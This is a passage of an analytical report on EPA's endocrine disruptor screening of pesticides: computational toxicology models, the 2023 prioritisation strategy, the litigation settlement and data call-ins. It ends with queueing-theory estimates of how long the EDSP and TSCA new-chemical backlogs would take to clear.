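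The models also cover estrogen, the hormone system that mattered least in the List 1 results. None of the List 1 or List 2 chemicals with data had a positive estrogen agonist score, whereas all 18 chemicals that EPA escalated in 2015 had shown potential interaction with the thyroid system, for which there is no model. But the models make screening much faster for estrogen-like effects, the only kind that Congress required EPA to look for. They have scored 1,812 chemicals, including 387 active and 364 inert pesticide ingredients, compared with the 52 chemicals that went through the original battery.

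Tier 2 testing is still needed with a faster screen, and EPA warned in its 2015 notice against equating a positive score with endocrine disruption.

### Known limits

Most of the assays don't reproduce what the liver does to a chemical, so they can miss one that becomes active only after the body converts it. Browne replied that the uterotrophic test has much the same weakness when technicians inject the chemical. The model also detected both the insecticide methoxychlor (score 0.25) and the more potent substance the body makes from it (0.57), but detecting a breakdown product this way requires knowing which one to test. Browne's better answer was that the pubertal female test, in which rats receive the chemical by mouth, could catch what the assays miss, but relying on it means keeping a slow animal test.

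Volatile chemicals and chemicals that do not dissolve well are hard to test in plates, as they are in the older cell tests.

A chemical can also disrupt hormones without acting on a receptor. DEHP, TURI's main example, interferes with testosterone before the hormone reaches the androgen receptor, so a model of receptor activity misses it. TURI expects the models to perform poorly on phthalates, PFAS (a large family of persistent fluorinated chemicals), and chemicals that affect the thyroid or hormone production. It also warns that the correction for cell death could hide real hormonal activity in a very toxic chemical. ToxCast now includes an assay for hormone production, but neither receptor model uses it.

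European regulators accept the estrogen model with similar reservations. Their *Guidance for the identification of endocrine disruptors* cites Browne's finding that the assays cover the estrogen receptor pathway comprehensively. But it recommends always investigating hormone production together with estrogen and androgen activity, and it advises against interpreting negative results in isolation.

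### From the 2015 notice to the 2023 white paper

EPA took the estrogen model to its Scientific Advisory Panel in December 2014. The panel fully endorsed it as a replacement for the two cell tests but could not agree on whether it could also replace the uterotrophic test in animals. EPA responded with Browne's paper, which argued that the animal test would add nothing if a chemical already had a model score. The journal received the paper on May 29, 2015. An EPA official signed the notice adopting its conclusion on June 11, one day before the journal accepted the paper and before the panel had a chance to consider the new analysis.

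Under the notice, a company that received a test order could meet the three estrogen requirements by citing an existing ToxCast score, running the 18 assays on its chemical, or running the original tests. EPA also suggested it might reconsider List 2 because it already had scores for many of the chemicals on it. The Endocrine Society (2015), a professional association of hormone researchers and doctors, applauded EPA for developing a way to screen thousands of chemicals quickly.

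In a press release quoted by AIHA (2015), an association for workplace health specialists, EPA forecast results for almost 3,000 chemicals by fiscal year 2016. It also said that androgen and thyroid models, then in rapid development, would provide alternatives for the other eight tests.

Progress was much slower. The Scientific Advisory Panel did not review the androgen model until November 2017, when it also considered an automated hormone-production test and EPA's early work on the thyroid. EPA promised its auditors a white paper on the new methods by the end of 2021 but released a draft more than a year late, on January 19, 2023. It asked for public comments in the notice *Availability of New Approach Methodologies in the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program*. The draft added the androgen binding test to the three estrogen tests that EPA had been willing to replace since 2015.

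NIEHS, the US environmental health research institute, quoted Nicole Kleinstreuer praising EPA for "leading the charge" in bringing the new methods into regulation. She had led development of the androgen model and co-authored Browne's paper, so she was not a neutral judge.

The Environmental Protection Network, the association of former EPA staff, gave the most useful criticism. Its main authors had helped to design the program in the 1990s. They accepted all four replacements and agreed with EPA that the androgen model could not replace the Hershberger test in rats, because the two gave different results for a number of chemicals. Their objections concerned what was missing from the paper:

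- EPA had not compared the models with the pubertal or fish tests, so nobody knew how much of those tests the models could replace.
- There was no agreed standard for validating automated tests, and many scientists remained skeptical of the newer approach.
- The paper did not mention an automated aromatase test, although published studies claimed to have validated one.
- The assays do not cover every effect of estrogen, such as its role in the development of the brain.

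More broadly, the network complained that EPA had put most of its effort into research instead of the screening Congress had ordered. It urged the agency to order Tier 2 studies on the 18 List 1 chemicals and to start screening the List 2 pesticides with whatever validated tests it had. It warned against using the new models to revise List 2 first, because that would probably take another year or more.

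This is a strong argument because the models did not require EPA to stop. Under the 2015 notice, companies could have used ToxCast scores in place of three tests and run the other eight as before. For chemicals that already had scores, this would have immediately saved money and spared animals.

### The models since 2023

Nelms and colleagues report that the full battery of assays behind the estrogen model is no longer available, and Bever and colleagues report the same for several assays behind the androgen model, including the receptor binding assays. EPA can still use the scores it has, but companies can no longer produce new estrogen scores with the same 18 assays, an option the 2015 notice gave them.

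EPA scientists and contractors have looked for smaller sets of assays that could replace the full set. Earlier researchers had tested all 65,535 combinations of the 16 assays that detect estrogen agonists and found that four assays could reproduce the full model's results with 98 percent sensitivity and 92 percent specificity. Nelms and colleagues counted 122 false positives and 2 false negatives for the four-assay version. Most of the false positives scored just above the cutoff. That balance of errors is good for a screen, but one of the four is a discontinued binding assay, so EPA would have to find a substitute and check that it performs as well.

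For androgens, Bever and colleagues needed at least nine assays to reach 95 percent sensitivity for both activation and blocking. In a simulation, they reduced the work further by testing every chemical with six assays, then using the other three only on chemicals structurally similar to the agonists they had found. This took 48 percent of the resources needed to run the full models. Both papers compared a smaller model with a larger one and treated the larger model's results as correct, including any mistakes.

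Nelms and colleagues also checked how well the scored chemicals represent the rest. They sorted 6,947 chemicals from EPA's list into 826 groups by structural similarity. The estrogen model had scored at least one chemical in 557 of the groups and none in the other 269, about a third.

Other researchers are trying to predict effects in live animals. *Multimodal Cross-Attentive Graph-Based Framework for Predicting In Vivo Endocrine Disruptors* describes a machine-learning model that first predicts the results of 46 ToxCast and related assays from data on 7,956 chemicals, then uses those results to predict effects in live animals. Like EPA's models, it covers the estrogen and androgen pathways but not the thyroid.

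In July 2025, EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Chemical Screening and Testing Progress* reported "partial screening results for over 1800 chemicals", almost the same wording as in the 2015 notice, and still described models for other hormone pathways as future work. EPA did use the existing scores in late 2023 to help sort 317 pesticide cases.

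## Setting priorities and requesting data since 2023

EPA sorted those 317 cases under a strategy it published on October 27, 2023, to restart the program. EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Update* (2023), a slide presentation from the following month, lists the 2021 audit and a December 2022 lawsuit among the reasons for the strategy. EPA would assess effects on people first, use existing studies, and request new data through its ongoing pesticide reviews. It would no longer try to put every pesticide through all 11 Tier 1 tests.

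### What EPA changed

The strategy covers conventional pesticides, which are mostly synthetic chemicals such as farm herbicides and household insecticides. It leaves out inert ingredients, biopesticides, and active ingredients used only against microbes.

EPA now generally requires endocrine data through a data call-in under the pesticide law instead of a test order. A company has to respond to a call-in to keep its registration. OMB had already approved the paperwork for call-ins, so EPA avoided a separate review like the one that delayed the first test orders.

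A single call-in can also cover both tiers. EPA planned to state in each call-in that it might require Tier 2 studies, depending on the Tier 1 results. After the first batch, by contrast, a chemical could move to Tier 2 only with a new decision from EPA's leaders.

EPA treats an application for a new pesticide as incomplete if it lacks an adequate reproduction study or equivalent data, and does not review it further. The product stays off the market, so the company bears the cost of any delay.

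For older pesticides, which stay on sale in the meantime, EPA relies on the deadlines of registration review. Pesticides registered before October 2007 had a deadline of October 2026. But according to the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on EPA's White Paper "Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP)"* (2024), nearly all of EPA's review decisions so far have been "interim" ones with a standard paragraph acknowledging that the endocrine assessment is incomplete. EPA could therefore issue a decision on a pesticide and leave the endocrine part for later. The strategy is also not binding, and EPA may depart from it without notice.

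EPA also defined when it would consider its work on a chemical's effects in humans complete. It can exempt the chemical or rely on its earlier argument that a limit based on a more sensitive, non-hormonal effect also protects against hormonal ones. If the most sensitive effect is hormonal, EPA sets the limit to prevent that effect, as it has done for the insecticide fipronil, which affects the thyroid.

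These rules allow EPA to finish a case without deciding whether the pesticide is an endocrine disruptor. EPA can therefore reach decisions more easily and still answer the question that matters most for setting an exposure limit. However, the number of completed cases will not show how many pesticides disrupt hormones.

### Why a reproduction study can replace Tier 1

EPA updated the two-generation rat study in 1998 and soon began requiring the new version for every new conventional pesticide. It therefore already has the Tier 2 study of estrogen and androgen effects in mammals for many pesticides that never went through the screening tests.

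In such a case, a Tier 1 result would rarely change EPA's decision, because the Tier 2 result overrides it. EPA would look for more data only in exceptional situations, such as an ambiguous result from the reproduction study.

Studies that followed the pre-1998 method do not qualify, but EPA accepts an extended one-generation study, a newer alternative that provides the same estrogen and androgen data.

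This policy settled an old dispute over whether EPA would still demand Tier 1 tests when it had adequate Tier 2 data. EPA acknowledged that companies and other interested groups had heard different messages about this over the years.

### How EPA handles thyroid effects

The two-generation study does not require thyroid hormone measurements, so EPA assesses the thyroid separately. The agency accepts either an extended one-generation study that includes the thyroid or a comparative thyroid assay, which examines thyroid effects at several life stages.

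Most pesticides have neither study. For these, reviewers check thyroid weight and tissue in the longer toxicity studies that companies submit for registration. If they find no sign of harm, EPA concludes that it needs no more thyroid data for now. If they do, an internal council considers the chemical's toxicity, people's exposure and the estimated risk, usually to decide whether to recommend a comparative thyroid assay.

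After the council makes a recommendation, the pesticide office's regulatory divisions still decide whether and when to send a call-in. Cases could stall between recommendation and order, as they did after 2015.

EPA does not require the two specialized studies for every pesticide because they use many animals, few laboratories can do them properly, and taking enough blood from very young rats is difficult. In 2018 the OECD added thyroid hormone measurements to its standard 28-day and 90-day rat studies, which would provide some of the missing data at less cost. But EPA lets companies choose between its own methods and the OECD's, and as of 2023 most applications for new pesticides did not use the updated OECD versions. EPA planned to ask its Scientific Advisory Panel in 2025 to review possible changes to its approach.

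### Sorting the 459 cases

In August 2023, EPA had 459 conventional pesticide cases in registration review that lacked both a final decision and an endocrine decision. A case covers one or more related active ingredients.

| Step | Cases | Share of the 403 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional cases awaiting decisions | 459 | |
| Exempt from endocrine testing | 7 | |
| On List 1, which EPA handles separately | 49 | |
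| Cases left to sort (459 − 7 − 49) | 403 | 100% |
| Adequate reproduction study | 86 | 21% |
| Group 1: no adequate study, positive model score | 30 | 7% |
| Group 2: no adequate study, no model score | 126 | 31% |
| Group 3: no adequate study, negative model scores | 161 | 40% |

Of the 86 cases with an adequate study, 82 had the two-generation version and four had the extended one-generation version. EPA needs no further estrogen or androgen data for these cases, but it still has to assess thyroid effects and write its decisions.

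The remaining 317 cases lacked either study. The ToxCast models had scored 191 of them for the estrogen receptor, the androgen receptor or both, and 30 were positive. EPA decided to ask for data on those 30 first. It said that testing hundreds of pesticides immediately could overwhelm the laboratories and that it lacked the resources to identify every data gap at once.

About 16 percent of the scored cases were positive. If the same share of Group 2 were active, about 20 of its 126 cases would belong in Group 1. But Group 2 differs from the scored cases in ways that could change the rate. It includes gases such as phosphine and methyl bromide, minerals such as sulfur and copper sulfate, and widely used herbicides such as dicamba and paraquat.

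EPA planned to check first whether it could exempt any Group 2 chemicals, then search for existing data on the others and request new tests only where it still needed them. It would examine Group 3 cases as they came up in registration review.

### The lawsuit and the settlement

Farmworker and environmental health groups, led by Alianza Nacional de Campesinas, sued EPA in federal court in California on December 20, 2022, alleging that it had broken the law by not implementing the program and not testing all pesticide chemicals. EPA's 2023 strategy was partly a response to the suit, but it gave no date for completing any of the chemical groups. In February 2024, the Environmental Protection Network complained that EPA had not even said when it would decide on the 86 cases with adequate studies.

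EPA proposed a partial settlement and consent decree in October 2024 and, according to EPA (2025), finalized the settlement on December 12. Under the agreement, EPA has to publish regular updates on its data call-ins. Beyond Pesticides (2024), an advocacy group, gives further terms of the proposal, some of them from a press release by the plaintiffs' lawyers:

- EPA will collect and assess endocrine data over the next five years, through registration reviews and applications for new pesticides.
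- It will listen to farmworkers' input on specific pesticides.
- It will complete its assessment of 86 pesticides by 2034.

The 86 pesticides are presumably the 86 cases with adequate reproduction studies, since the numbers match. If so, EPA has until 2034 to finish the cases that needed no new estrogen or androgen tests, an average of about nine a year. Unlike the plaintiffs of 2001, these groups could obtain a deadline for completed assessments, because EPA now had a sorted list.

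The Center for Food Safety, one of the groups behind the suit, calls the agreement a landmark in its press release *EPA Ends Decades of Inaction on Assessing Endocrine-Disrupting Harms of Pesticides* (2024). The title overstates what EPA had done by then, since the agreement set future deadlines and the first call-ins had gone out only two weeks earlier.

### The first data call-ins

EPA aimed to send the Group 1 call-ins in spring 2024. It updated its list of chemicals on September 11 and sent the first notices on September 30. By late November it had sent notices on 24 chemicals.

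EPA's strategy called for five of the 11 Tier 1 tests: steroidogenesis, aromatase, Hershberger, pubertal male and pubertal female. Model scores replaced four of the others, and EPA left out the fish and amphibian tests because it was assessing only human effects. The five tests use 138 animals per chemical, compared with 595 for the full battery. A company can also submit an adequate reproduction study to meet the estrogen and androgen requirements.

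Subtracting 24 from the original 30 cases leaves six, but the list changed before EPA sent the notices. EPA's *Status of Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Data Call-In (DCI) Notices*, a table headed December 13, 2024, that includes some replies from 2025, has 33 chemical names. Nine of them have no call-in:

| Status in EPA's table | Number | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Removed from Group 1 | 4 | Acetochlor, fenitrothion, propanil, zoxamide |
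| Company is cancelling the registration | 1 | DCNA |
| No notice or issue date shown | 4 | Emamectin benzoate, prodiamine, triflumizole, triticonazole |

EPA had reviewed an adequate reproduction study on acetochlor before it published the strategy, so the chemical should not have been in Group 1. Fenitrothion has no US registration, only limits for residues on imported food. EPA gave no reason on the page for removing the other two. The last four chemicals have company names beside them, which suggests EPA still meant to send notices.

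Companies had 90 days to reply. Few of them promised new tests:

| Replies for each chemical | Chemicals |
|---|---|
| At least one company is developing new data | 6 |
| Companies requested waivers, offered existing studies or did both, but none is developing new data | 17 |
| The only company involved is cancelling its registration | 1 |

For 18 of the 24 chemicals, at least one company requested a waiver, and EPA's table shows no decision on any of these requests. EPA granted only 23 percent of the waivers in Bishop and Willett's sample from the first batch, but it has since explained more clearly which existing studies it will accept. Granting most of the waivers could be a sensible use of good data, or it could leave the positive model scores unexplained. Outsiders could tell which only if EPA published its reasons.

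DDAC, a disinfectant ingredient, drew by far the most replies. EPA sent notices on it to nearly 100 companies, and most claimed an exemption for products made with someone else's active ingredient. Five offered to share the cost of testing, but none said it was developing data. That exemption works only if another company supplies the data, so the number of replies is a poor guide to whether EPA will get a study.

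The data are due between September 30 and November 22, 2028, four years after EPA sent the notices and about five years after it announced the strategy. The schedule is twice as long as the one for the 2009 orders and allows more time for waiver decisions and laboratory delays. It also means EPA may have no new test results on most of Group 1 until two years after the 2026 deadline for reviewing older pesticides.

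### Groups 2 and 3 by March 2026

EPA expected to start drafting data call-ins for Group 2 in 2025. By March 31, 2026, it had sent one, according to EPA's *Status of Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Priority Group 2 and 3 Chemicals*. EPA sent that call-in, for tolclofos-methyl, to Valent USA on January 26, 2026, after identifying the missing data in a registration review work plan.

Six other entries in the table have a status. EPA had enough data to make decisions on three chemicals (4-CPA, ancymidol and the insect repellent DEET). It had exempted propionic acid and urea sulfate, and it had removed soap salts because they are a biopesticide. The status of the remaining entries is blank. EPA had originally placed 287 cases in the two groups.

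A blank entry does not necessarily mean that EPA is late, because the agency decided to handle these groups through scheduled registration reviews. Tolclofos-methyl went through that process as planned, but under this approach a pesticide can wait years for its review. EPA's program page, updated in August 2026, links to both status tables but gives no newer figures.

### The 2023 conclusions on List 1

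EPA published its final human-health decisions on the 52 List 1 chemicals alongside the strategy. It concluded that it had enough data to assess their effects on the human estrogen, androgen and thyroid systems, so it no longer needed any of the five human-health studies it had recommended in 2015. For wildlife, EPA had enough data on 35 chemicals and recommended more testing for the other 17.

| Chemicals for which EPA wanted Tier 2 data | June 2015 | Mid-2021 | October 2023 |
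|---|---|---|---|
| Human health | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Wildlife | 17 | 17, but a draft proposed 0 | 17 |

The wildlife figure matches the 2015 recommendations. EPA had apparently decided not to adopt the unpublished 2021 draft. But it set no date for the tests and left them for future updates to the program.

There was more evidence against these 17 chemicals, which had gone through the full Tier 1 battery, than against those in Group 1, which had only a positive score from a model. EPA nevertheless requested data on Group 1 first because it had put human effects ahead of effects on wildlife. The Environmental Protection Network accepted EPA's approach to human risk but asked for a timetable for the wildlife assessments. It also wanted EPA to invite new scientific evidence on List 1 because more than a decade had passed since the first orders.

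The network asked EPA to set criteria for reviewing a registered pesticide ahead of schedule when a new study shows significant and unexpected risks. It cited DCPA, one of the chemicals EPA had escalated in 2015, as a recent example.

### Objections to what EPA postponed

Beyond Pesticides objected that EPA was departing from its 1998 advisory committee's advice to cover wildlife. EPA answered that the law lets it decide whether to do so. The agency also considers the science on human hormones more developed than the science on most wildlife, and expects its measures to protect endangered species to reduce wildlife's exposure to pesticides in general.

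Reducing exposure to a pesticide would help even where nobody knows how it acts, but EPA needs data on the doses that cause harm to tell whether the reduction is large enough. The Environmental Protection Network agreed that people should come first and suggested that EPA also search the scientific literature for hormonal effects in wildlife. This would add little cost because EPA already searches that literature for each registration review.

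European regulators assess pesticide ingredients for endocrine effects on both people and wildlife. By the network's count, they had finished 40 assessments under rules that took effect in November 2018. They identified six endocrine disruptors for human health and three for wildlife, and cleared 28 ingredients. These results show that regulators can reach conclusions on a modest number of pesticides within about five years, though 51 more assessments were still in progress.

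EPA postponed inert and antimicrobial ingredients, saying they have a wider range of uses and chemistries than conventional pesticides. The network disagreed about antimicrobials, arguing that conventional pesticides vary at least as much. It pointed to triclosan, a widely used antimicrobial that it described as a known endocrine disruptor.

It proposed starting with new inert ingredients before turning to older ones. Companies already have to show that a new inert ingredient in a food-use pesticide is safe, and EPA receives few such applications each year. Requiring endocrine data as well would add little to EPA's workload and would stop the number of untested inerts from growing. EPA would still need a plan for the older inerts, since the law covers them too.

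The network recommended a comparative thyroid assay for each of the 82 cases that rely on a two-generation study, unless EPA had adequate thyroid data from other sources. Otherwise, EPA might have to repeat its risk assessment when the missing data arrived. EPA replies in its strategy that routine studies already examine the thyroid gland and that rats are a sensitive model for people.

EPA's argument is reasonable for adults, but the comparative assay exists because fetuses and young animals may respond differently. The frequent thyroid findings on List 1 also give EPA reason to be careful. But testing all 82 cases at once could exceed the capacity of the few laboratories that can run the assay.

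The sorting has a similar weakness because the models do not cover effects on the thyroid or hormone production. A pesticide with these effects can receive negative scores and end up in Group 3, the lowest-priority group. Fipronil is in Group 3 even though EPA bases most of its limits for fipronil on thyroid effects. EPA already knew about that hazard, but a less-studied pesticide with the same effect could wait in Group 3 without anyone noticing.

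EPA responds that a negative score only postpones a case and does not clear it, and that it checks the thyroid separately in every registration review. The network supported using the scores but wanted EPA to let the public nominate chemicals for Group 1, especially those with signs of thyroid activity. It also suggested testing the Group 2 pesticides in any validated cell assays still available, so that EPA could move each one to Group 1 or Group 3 before requesting animal tests.

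## Calculating whether a tiered program can keep up

EPA sent data call-ins on 25 pesticides in the 29 months after it published its 2023 strategy. Whether a program at that pace can reach all its cases depends on how many new cases arrive each year, how many each tier can complete, and what share goes on to the second tier.

In the earlier example of the elevator inspector and the load-test engineer, the city starts with 100 unchecked elevators. Suppose it also installs 12 new ones a year.

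| Symbol | Meaning | Elevators |
|---|---|---|
| a | New cases per year | 12 |
| c1 | Cases the first tier can complete per year | 20 |
| c2 | Cases the second tier can complete per year | 2 |
| p | Share of screened cases that go to the second tier | 25% |

### The formulas

The first tier keeps up in the long run if a, the number of chemicals arriving each year, is less than c1, the number it can screen each year. Similarly, an elevator inspector who can check 20 elevators a year will eventually clear his backlog if only 12 new ones need inspection each year.

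The second tier keeps up if p × a is less than c2. Here p × a is a quarter of 12, or 3 elevators a year, and the engineer can test only 2, so her queue will grow by one a year for as long as the city keeps building. At first it grows by 3 a year, because the inspector sends her 5 a year while he works through the old elevators at 20 a year.

A tier also needs spare capacity because cases arrive at irregular intervals. If arrivals and inspection times vary at random, a standard formula gives a single inspector's average time from arrival to completion as 1/(c − a) years, where c is the number of elevators he can inspect in a year and a is the number that arrive. If he can inspect 20 a year, the average is about five weeks with 10 arrivals, six months with 18, and a year with 19. A manager who keeps every reviewer almost fully occupied will therefore have long delays, even though the program's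 annual capacity exceeds its workload.

A backlog of B cases takes B/(c − a) years to clear, where c is the number of cases that can be completed each year and a is the number of new cases that arrive, because only the capacity left over after new arrivals reduces the backlog. An inspector who has a backlog of 100 elevators and can inspect 20 a year while the city builds 12 more needs 100/(20 − 12), or 12.5, years to clear it. If the city stopped building elevators, he would need 5 years.

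The average wait is the number of cases in the queue divided by the number completed per year. This is Little's law, named after John Little, who published a proof in 1961. It applies to any queue that is stable over the long run, whatever order the cases are taken in. If 15 elevators are waiting for an engineer who tests 2 a year, the average wait is 7.5 years. When a queue is still growing, the same division gives the wait for a case that joins at the back now, provided the engineer takes cases in order and keeps testing at the same rate.

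Little's law also gives the longest queue a program can have and still meet a deadline. To keep the average wait for a load test to six months, the engineer could have only one elevator in her queue.

### How long the EDSP would take

The EPA Office of Inspector General counted 890 registered pesticides in 1999 and 1,315 in 2020, a net increase of about 20 a year. If companies cancelled 10 registrations a year, they must have obtained about 30 new ones.

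EPA published its conclusions on the first 52 chemicals 5.7 years after it sent the first test orders, a rate of about 9 a year. Even if EPA had kept up that pace, the number of unscreened pesticides would have grown by about 11 a year. EPA completed no other batch, and the number rose from 890 to 1,263.

The House Appropriations Committee wanted EPA to issue 25 test orders a year for List 2 chemicals. The third row of the table shows the result at that rate, assuming that each order covers one chemical and that EPA completes chemicals as quickly as it orders tests on them, although a test order only starts the work.

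| Chemicals completed per year | Years to clear 1,263 with no new pesticides | Years with 20 new pesticides a year |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 140 | Never |
| 15 | 84 | Never |
| 25 | 51 | 265 |
| 50 | 25 | 42 |
| 100 | 13 | 16 |

EPA reviewed the List 1 data at about 15 chemicals a year, and it has estimated that the current tests can handle 50 to 100 a year. Laboratories could therefore have cleared the backlog within a few decades, but the slower review limited the whole program. To finish in 20 years, EPA would have to complete about 83 chemicals a year, more than five times its review rate.

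The 265-year figure is very sensitive to errors in the counts, which the auditor called approximate. If the true number of pesticides in 1999 was 940 instead of 890, the figure falls to 177 years, and if it was 840, it rises to about 530. When capacity is only slightly higher than arrivals, a small error in either changes the result this much, so the figure supports only the conclusion that 25 a year is barely enough. The 51-year figure is much more stable because it does not depend on the growth rate.

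The rate of 9 a year has a different weakness. It is calculated from the time one batch took, but batches can overlap. If EPA had started a new batch of 52 chemicals every year, and each batch had taken 5.7 years, it would still have completed 52 chemicals a year once the first batch was done. By Little's law, it would then have had about 295 chemicals in progress at once. EPA never had the staff for that, but a program that takes years to test each chemical can still keep up if it tests enough of them at the same time.

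New pesticides also add less to the backlog than the auditor's comparison implies. New conventional pesticides usually come with the Tier 2 rat study of estrogen and androgen effects, so they add almost nothing to the backlog for those effects, and 51 years is a fairer estimate than 265. This reasoning does not apply to effects on the thyroid or on wildlife.

Making Tier 1 data a condition of registration, as the auditor suggested, would reduce *a* to zero without increasing *c*, though EPA would still have to read the data. This is probably the cheapest way to stop a backlog from growing.

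The backlog is smaller under EPA's 2023 sorting, in which the agency found 317 conventional pesticide cases with neither an adequate reproduction study nor its newer equivalent. EPA issued 25 call-ins in 29 months, or about 10 a year. At that rate, it would need about 28 more years to issue call-ins for the rest, and companies then have four years to submit data. The actual time could be much shorter, because EPA can also close cases with existing data or exemptions, and it ties most cases to scheduled reviews instead of working at a steady rate. But the 317 cases exclude inert ingredients, biopesticides and antimicrobials.

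### What a faster first tier does to the second

EPA's automated assays and computer models increase c1. The table below applies the 35 percent escalation rate from List 1 to the 1,263 unscreened pesticides. It assumes that no new pesticides arrive and that EPA can complete five Tier 2 cases a year, more than it has managed so far.

| Screened per year | Years to screen all | Waiting for Tier 2 when screening ends | Years until the last Tier 2 case is complete |
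|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 84 | 16 | 87 |
| 25 | 51 | 185 | 87 |
| 100 | 13 | 374 | 87 |
| 500 | 2.5 | 425 | 87 |

The last column is the same in every row because about 437 pesticides need Tier 2 testing however fast they are screened. At five a year, that testing takes 87 years. Faster screening only moves pesticides from the Tier 1 queue to the Tier 2 queue sooner.

The other 826 pesticides still get an answer within 2.5 years in the bottom row, rather than 84 years in the top row, and EPA learns early which suspect pesticides to test first. However, a program that reported only how many pesticides it had screened would claim to be 100 percent complete after 2.5 years, while 425 suspect pesticides were waiting to be tested.

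EPA could shorten the queue for Tier 2 by raising the number of chemicals it can test there each year (c2) or by lowering the share that Tier 1 sends on (p). With 20 new pesticides and five Tier 2 places a year, p would have to stay below 25 percent just to keep up. p depends heavily on the cutoff for a positive result. In EPA's estrogen model, lowering the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.01 would raise the share of positives from 7 to 15 percent, which would catch more weak estrogen mimics but roughly double the work for the next tier.

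A program that sets its cutoff to match its testing capacity will have a short queue whatever that capacity is, because the chemicals it has no room to test no longer count as suspect. EPA's unpublished re-evaluation of List 1 would likewise have removed most of the Tier 2 backlog without any new studies. To tell whether a second tier is catching up, an outsider needs to know how many cases it has completed as well as how long its queue is.

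EPA was slow to commit to counting completed tests. The EPA Office of Inspector General had asked for at least one performance measure that tracked progress in testing pesticides. In its reply, printed by the Office in 2021, EPA proposed to begin with short-term measures such as scientific publications, accepted new methods and exemptions granted. The number of publications can rise every year even while both queues grow. EPA put off a measure of pesticide testing until October 2024, explaining that tests can take years to produce conclusions.

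### Tests that would not change any decision

The calculations so far include every pesticide without an EDSP result in the backlog. One can object that a missing test matters only if its result could change what EPA does.

EPA already reasons this way about pesticides that have an adequate two-generation rat study. A Tier 1 result would rarely change the exposure limit for these pesticides.

As a rough rule, a test is worth doing if the probability that its result changes the decision, multiplied by the benefit of the better decision, is at least the cost of the test. If a $1 million battery of tests has a 1 percent chance of changing an exposure limit, the change must be worth at least $100 million. If the chance is 20 percent, $5 million is enough. The probability is highest for the chemicals regulators know least about, so a program that tests well-studied pesticides first gets less for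 its money.

The objection is valid for the 86 cases in the 2023 sorting that had adequate studies, but it doesn't apply to the other 317.

Even the 86 need a thyroid assessment and a published decision. That work has a separate capacity limit and backlog, and the 2024 settlement apparently gives EPA until 2034 to finish it. EPA also can't resolve the questions about fish and amphibians with a study on rats.

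A test should count as necessary if its result could change the decision the agency ought to make. If the agency considers only what it plans to do, it could dismiss the whole backlog because it already intends to keep the pesticides on sale and leave their limits unchanged, whatever the tests show.

A more useful count of the backlog would therefore be the number of chemicals that have neither a completed test nor a published reason for not testing. The auditor used this definition in its recommendations on List 2 and the Tier 2 chemicals, which EPA could satisfy with either one. In its reply, EPA added a third option for List 2, which was to reorder its evaluations and delay some decisions. That may be sensible planning, but the delayed chemicals would still be part of the backlog.

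### The US review of new industrial chemicals

The same formulas apply to programs with a different default outcome. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a company must notify EPA before making or importing a new industrial chemical and cannot sell it until EPA finishes its review.

Congress tightened the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) on June 22, 2016. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency had previously made a risk determination on about 20 percent of new chemicals and "dropped" the rest from review, which allowed them onto the market. Since 2016 it has had to make a determination on every notice, which it estimates increased its workload about fivefold. EPA has 90 days to review a standard notice and 30 to 60 days to review an exemption application. More than half of all submissions are exemption applications, mostly for chemicals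 made in small quantities.

EPA publishes how many notices it receives and completes in each fiscal year, which ends on September 30. The number pending is the 458 that were pending at the end of fiscal year 2016, plus the notices received since then, minus those completed.

| Fiscal year | Notices received | Completed | Pending at year end | Share of completed notices allowed without restrictions |
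|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 450 | 485 | 423 | 16% |
| 2018 | 413 | 262 | 574 | 16% |
| 2019 | 202 | 402 | 374 | 66% |
| 2020 | 194 | 319 | 249 | 55% |
| 2021 | 237 | 184 | 302 | 43% |
| 2022 | 229 | 147 | 384 | 23% |
| 2023 | 200 | 145 | 439 | 14% |
| 2024 | 192 | 216 | 415 | 19% |

By July 1, 2025, 436 notices were pending. EPA had completed 104 in the first nine months of that fiscal year, a rate of about 139 a year, which gives an average wait of 3.1 years by Little's law. With about 200 notices arriving a year, EPA could average 90 days per notice only if about 50 were pending at a time.

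EPA was still assessing the risks of 220 of the 436 chemicals and deciding how to manage the risks of another 71. The other 145, a third of the queue, were waiting for companies that could not sell their product until they acted. Companies had yet to send more information on 59 of these and had yet to sign the orders EPA had prepared to set conditions on the other 86. The prospect of sales does not make every applicant hurry, though some of these companies may have been negotiating the terms or may have lost interest.

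Companies withdrew 473 of the 2,299 notices that EPA counts as completed since 2016, about one in five. As with the inert ingredients that left List 1, these withdrawals shortened the queue without showing whether the chemicals were safe.

Repeated work also takes up capacity. In the same nine months, EPA completed 310 initial risk assessments of notices and exemption applications, and 94 further assessments, which it calls rework, to deal with new information or questions. If both kinds take similar effort, rework used 23 percent of the program's assessment capacity. A program can recover some of this capacity by requiring complete applications at the start, as new EPA rules of December 2024 aim to do.

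The total can also fall without progress on the longer reviews. Between February 1 and July 1, 2025, the number of submissions of all kinds under EPA review fell from 577 to 540. Exemption applications, which have shorter reviews, dropped by 41, while standard notices rose by 4.

The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) gives more recent totals. EPA had 571 submissions pending on June 1, 2026, down from 584 in January. The backlog fell by 13 in about five months, or roughly 31 a year, and at that rate EPA would need about 18 years to clear it. This calculation doesn't require separate figures for c and a, because the change in the backlog already measures the difference between them.

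*The TSCA Backlog* (2026), published by the American Chemistry Council, counts only standard notices. It reports that 416 of the 453 notices under review on May 28, 2026, were past the 90-day deadline and that 307 had been under review for more than a year. The council is a trade association that wants Congress to change the law, so it has an interest in presenting the delay as severe, but its figures fit the three-year wait that follows from EPA's own data.

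In *Pesticides and Chemicals 2025 Annual Report*, Prero, Culleen and colleagues, a group of lawyers in private practice, count fewer completions than EPA does. By their count, completions fell from 165 in 2024 to 135 in 2025, and the backlog grew by 19. The lawyers still see signs of improvement, noting that EPA decided on 18 notices received in fiscal year 2025 after an average of less than six months, compared with several years for notices in general. This comparison is misleading because a notice received and decided on in the same year cannot have waited longer than a year, and the average leaves out the slow notices from 2025 that were still in the queue.

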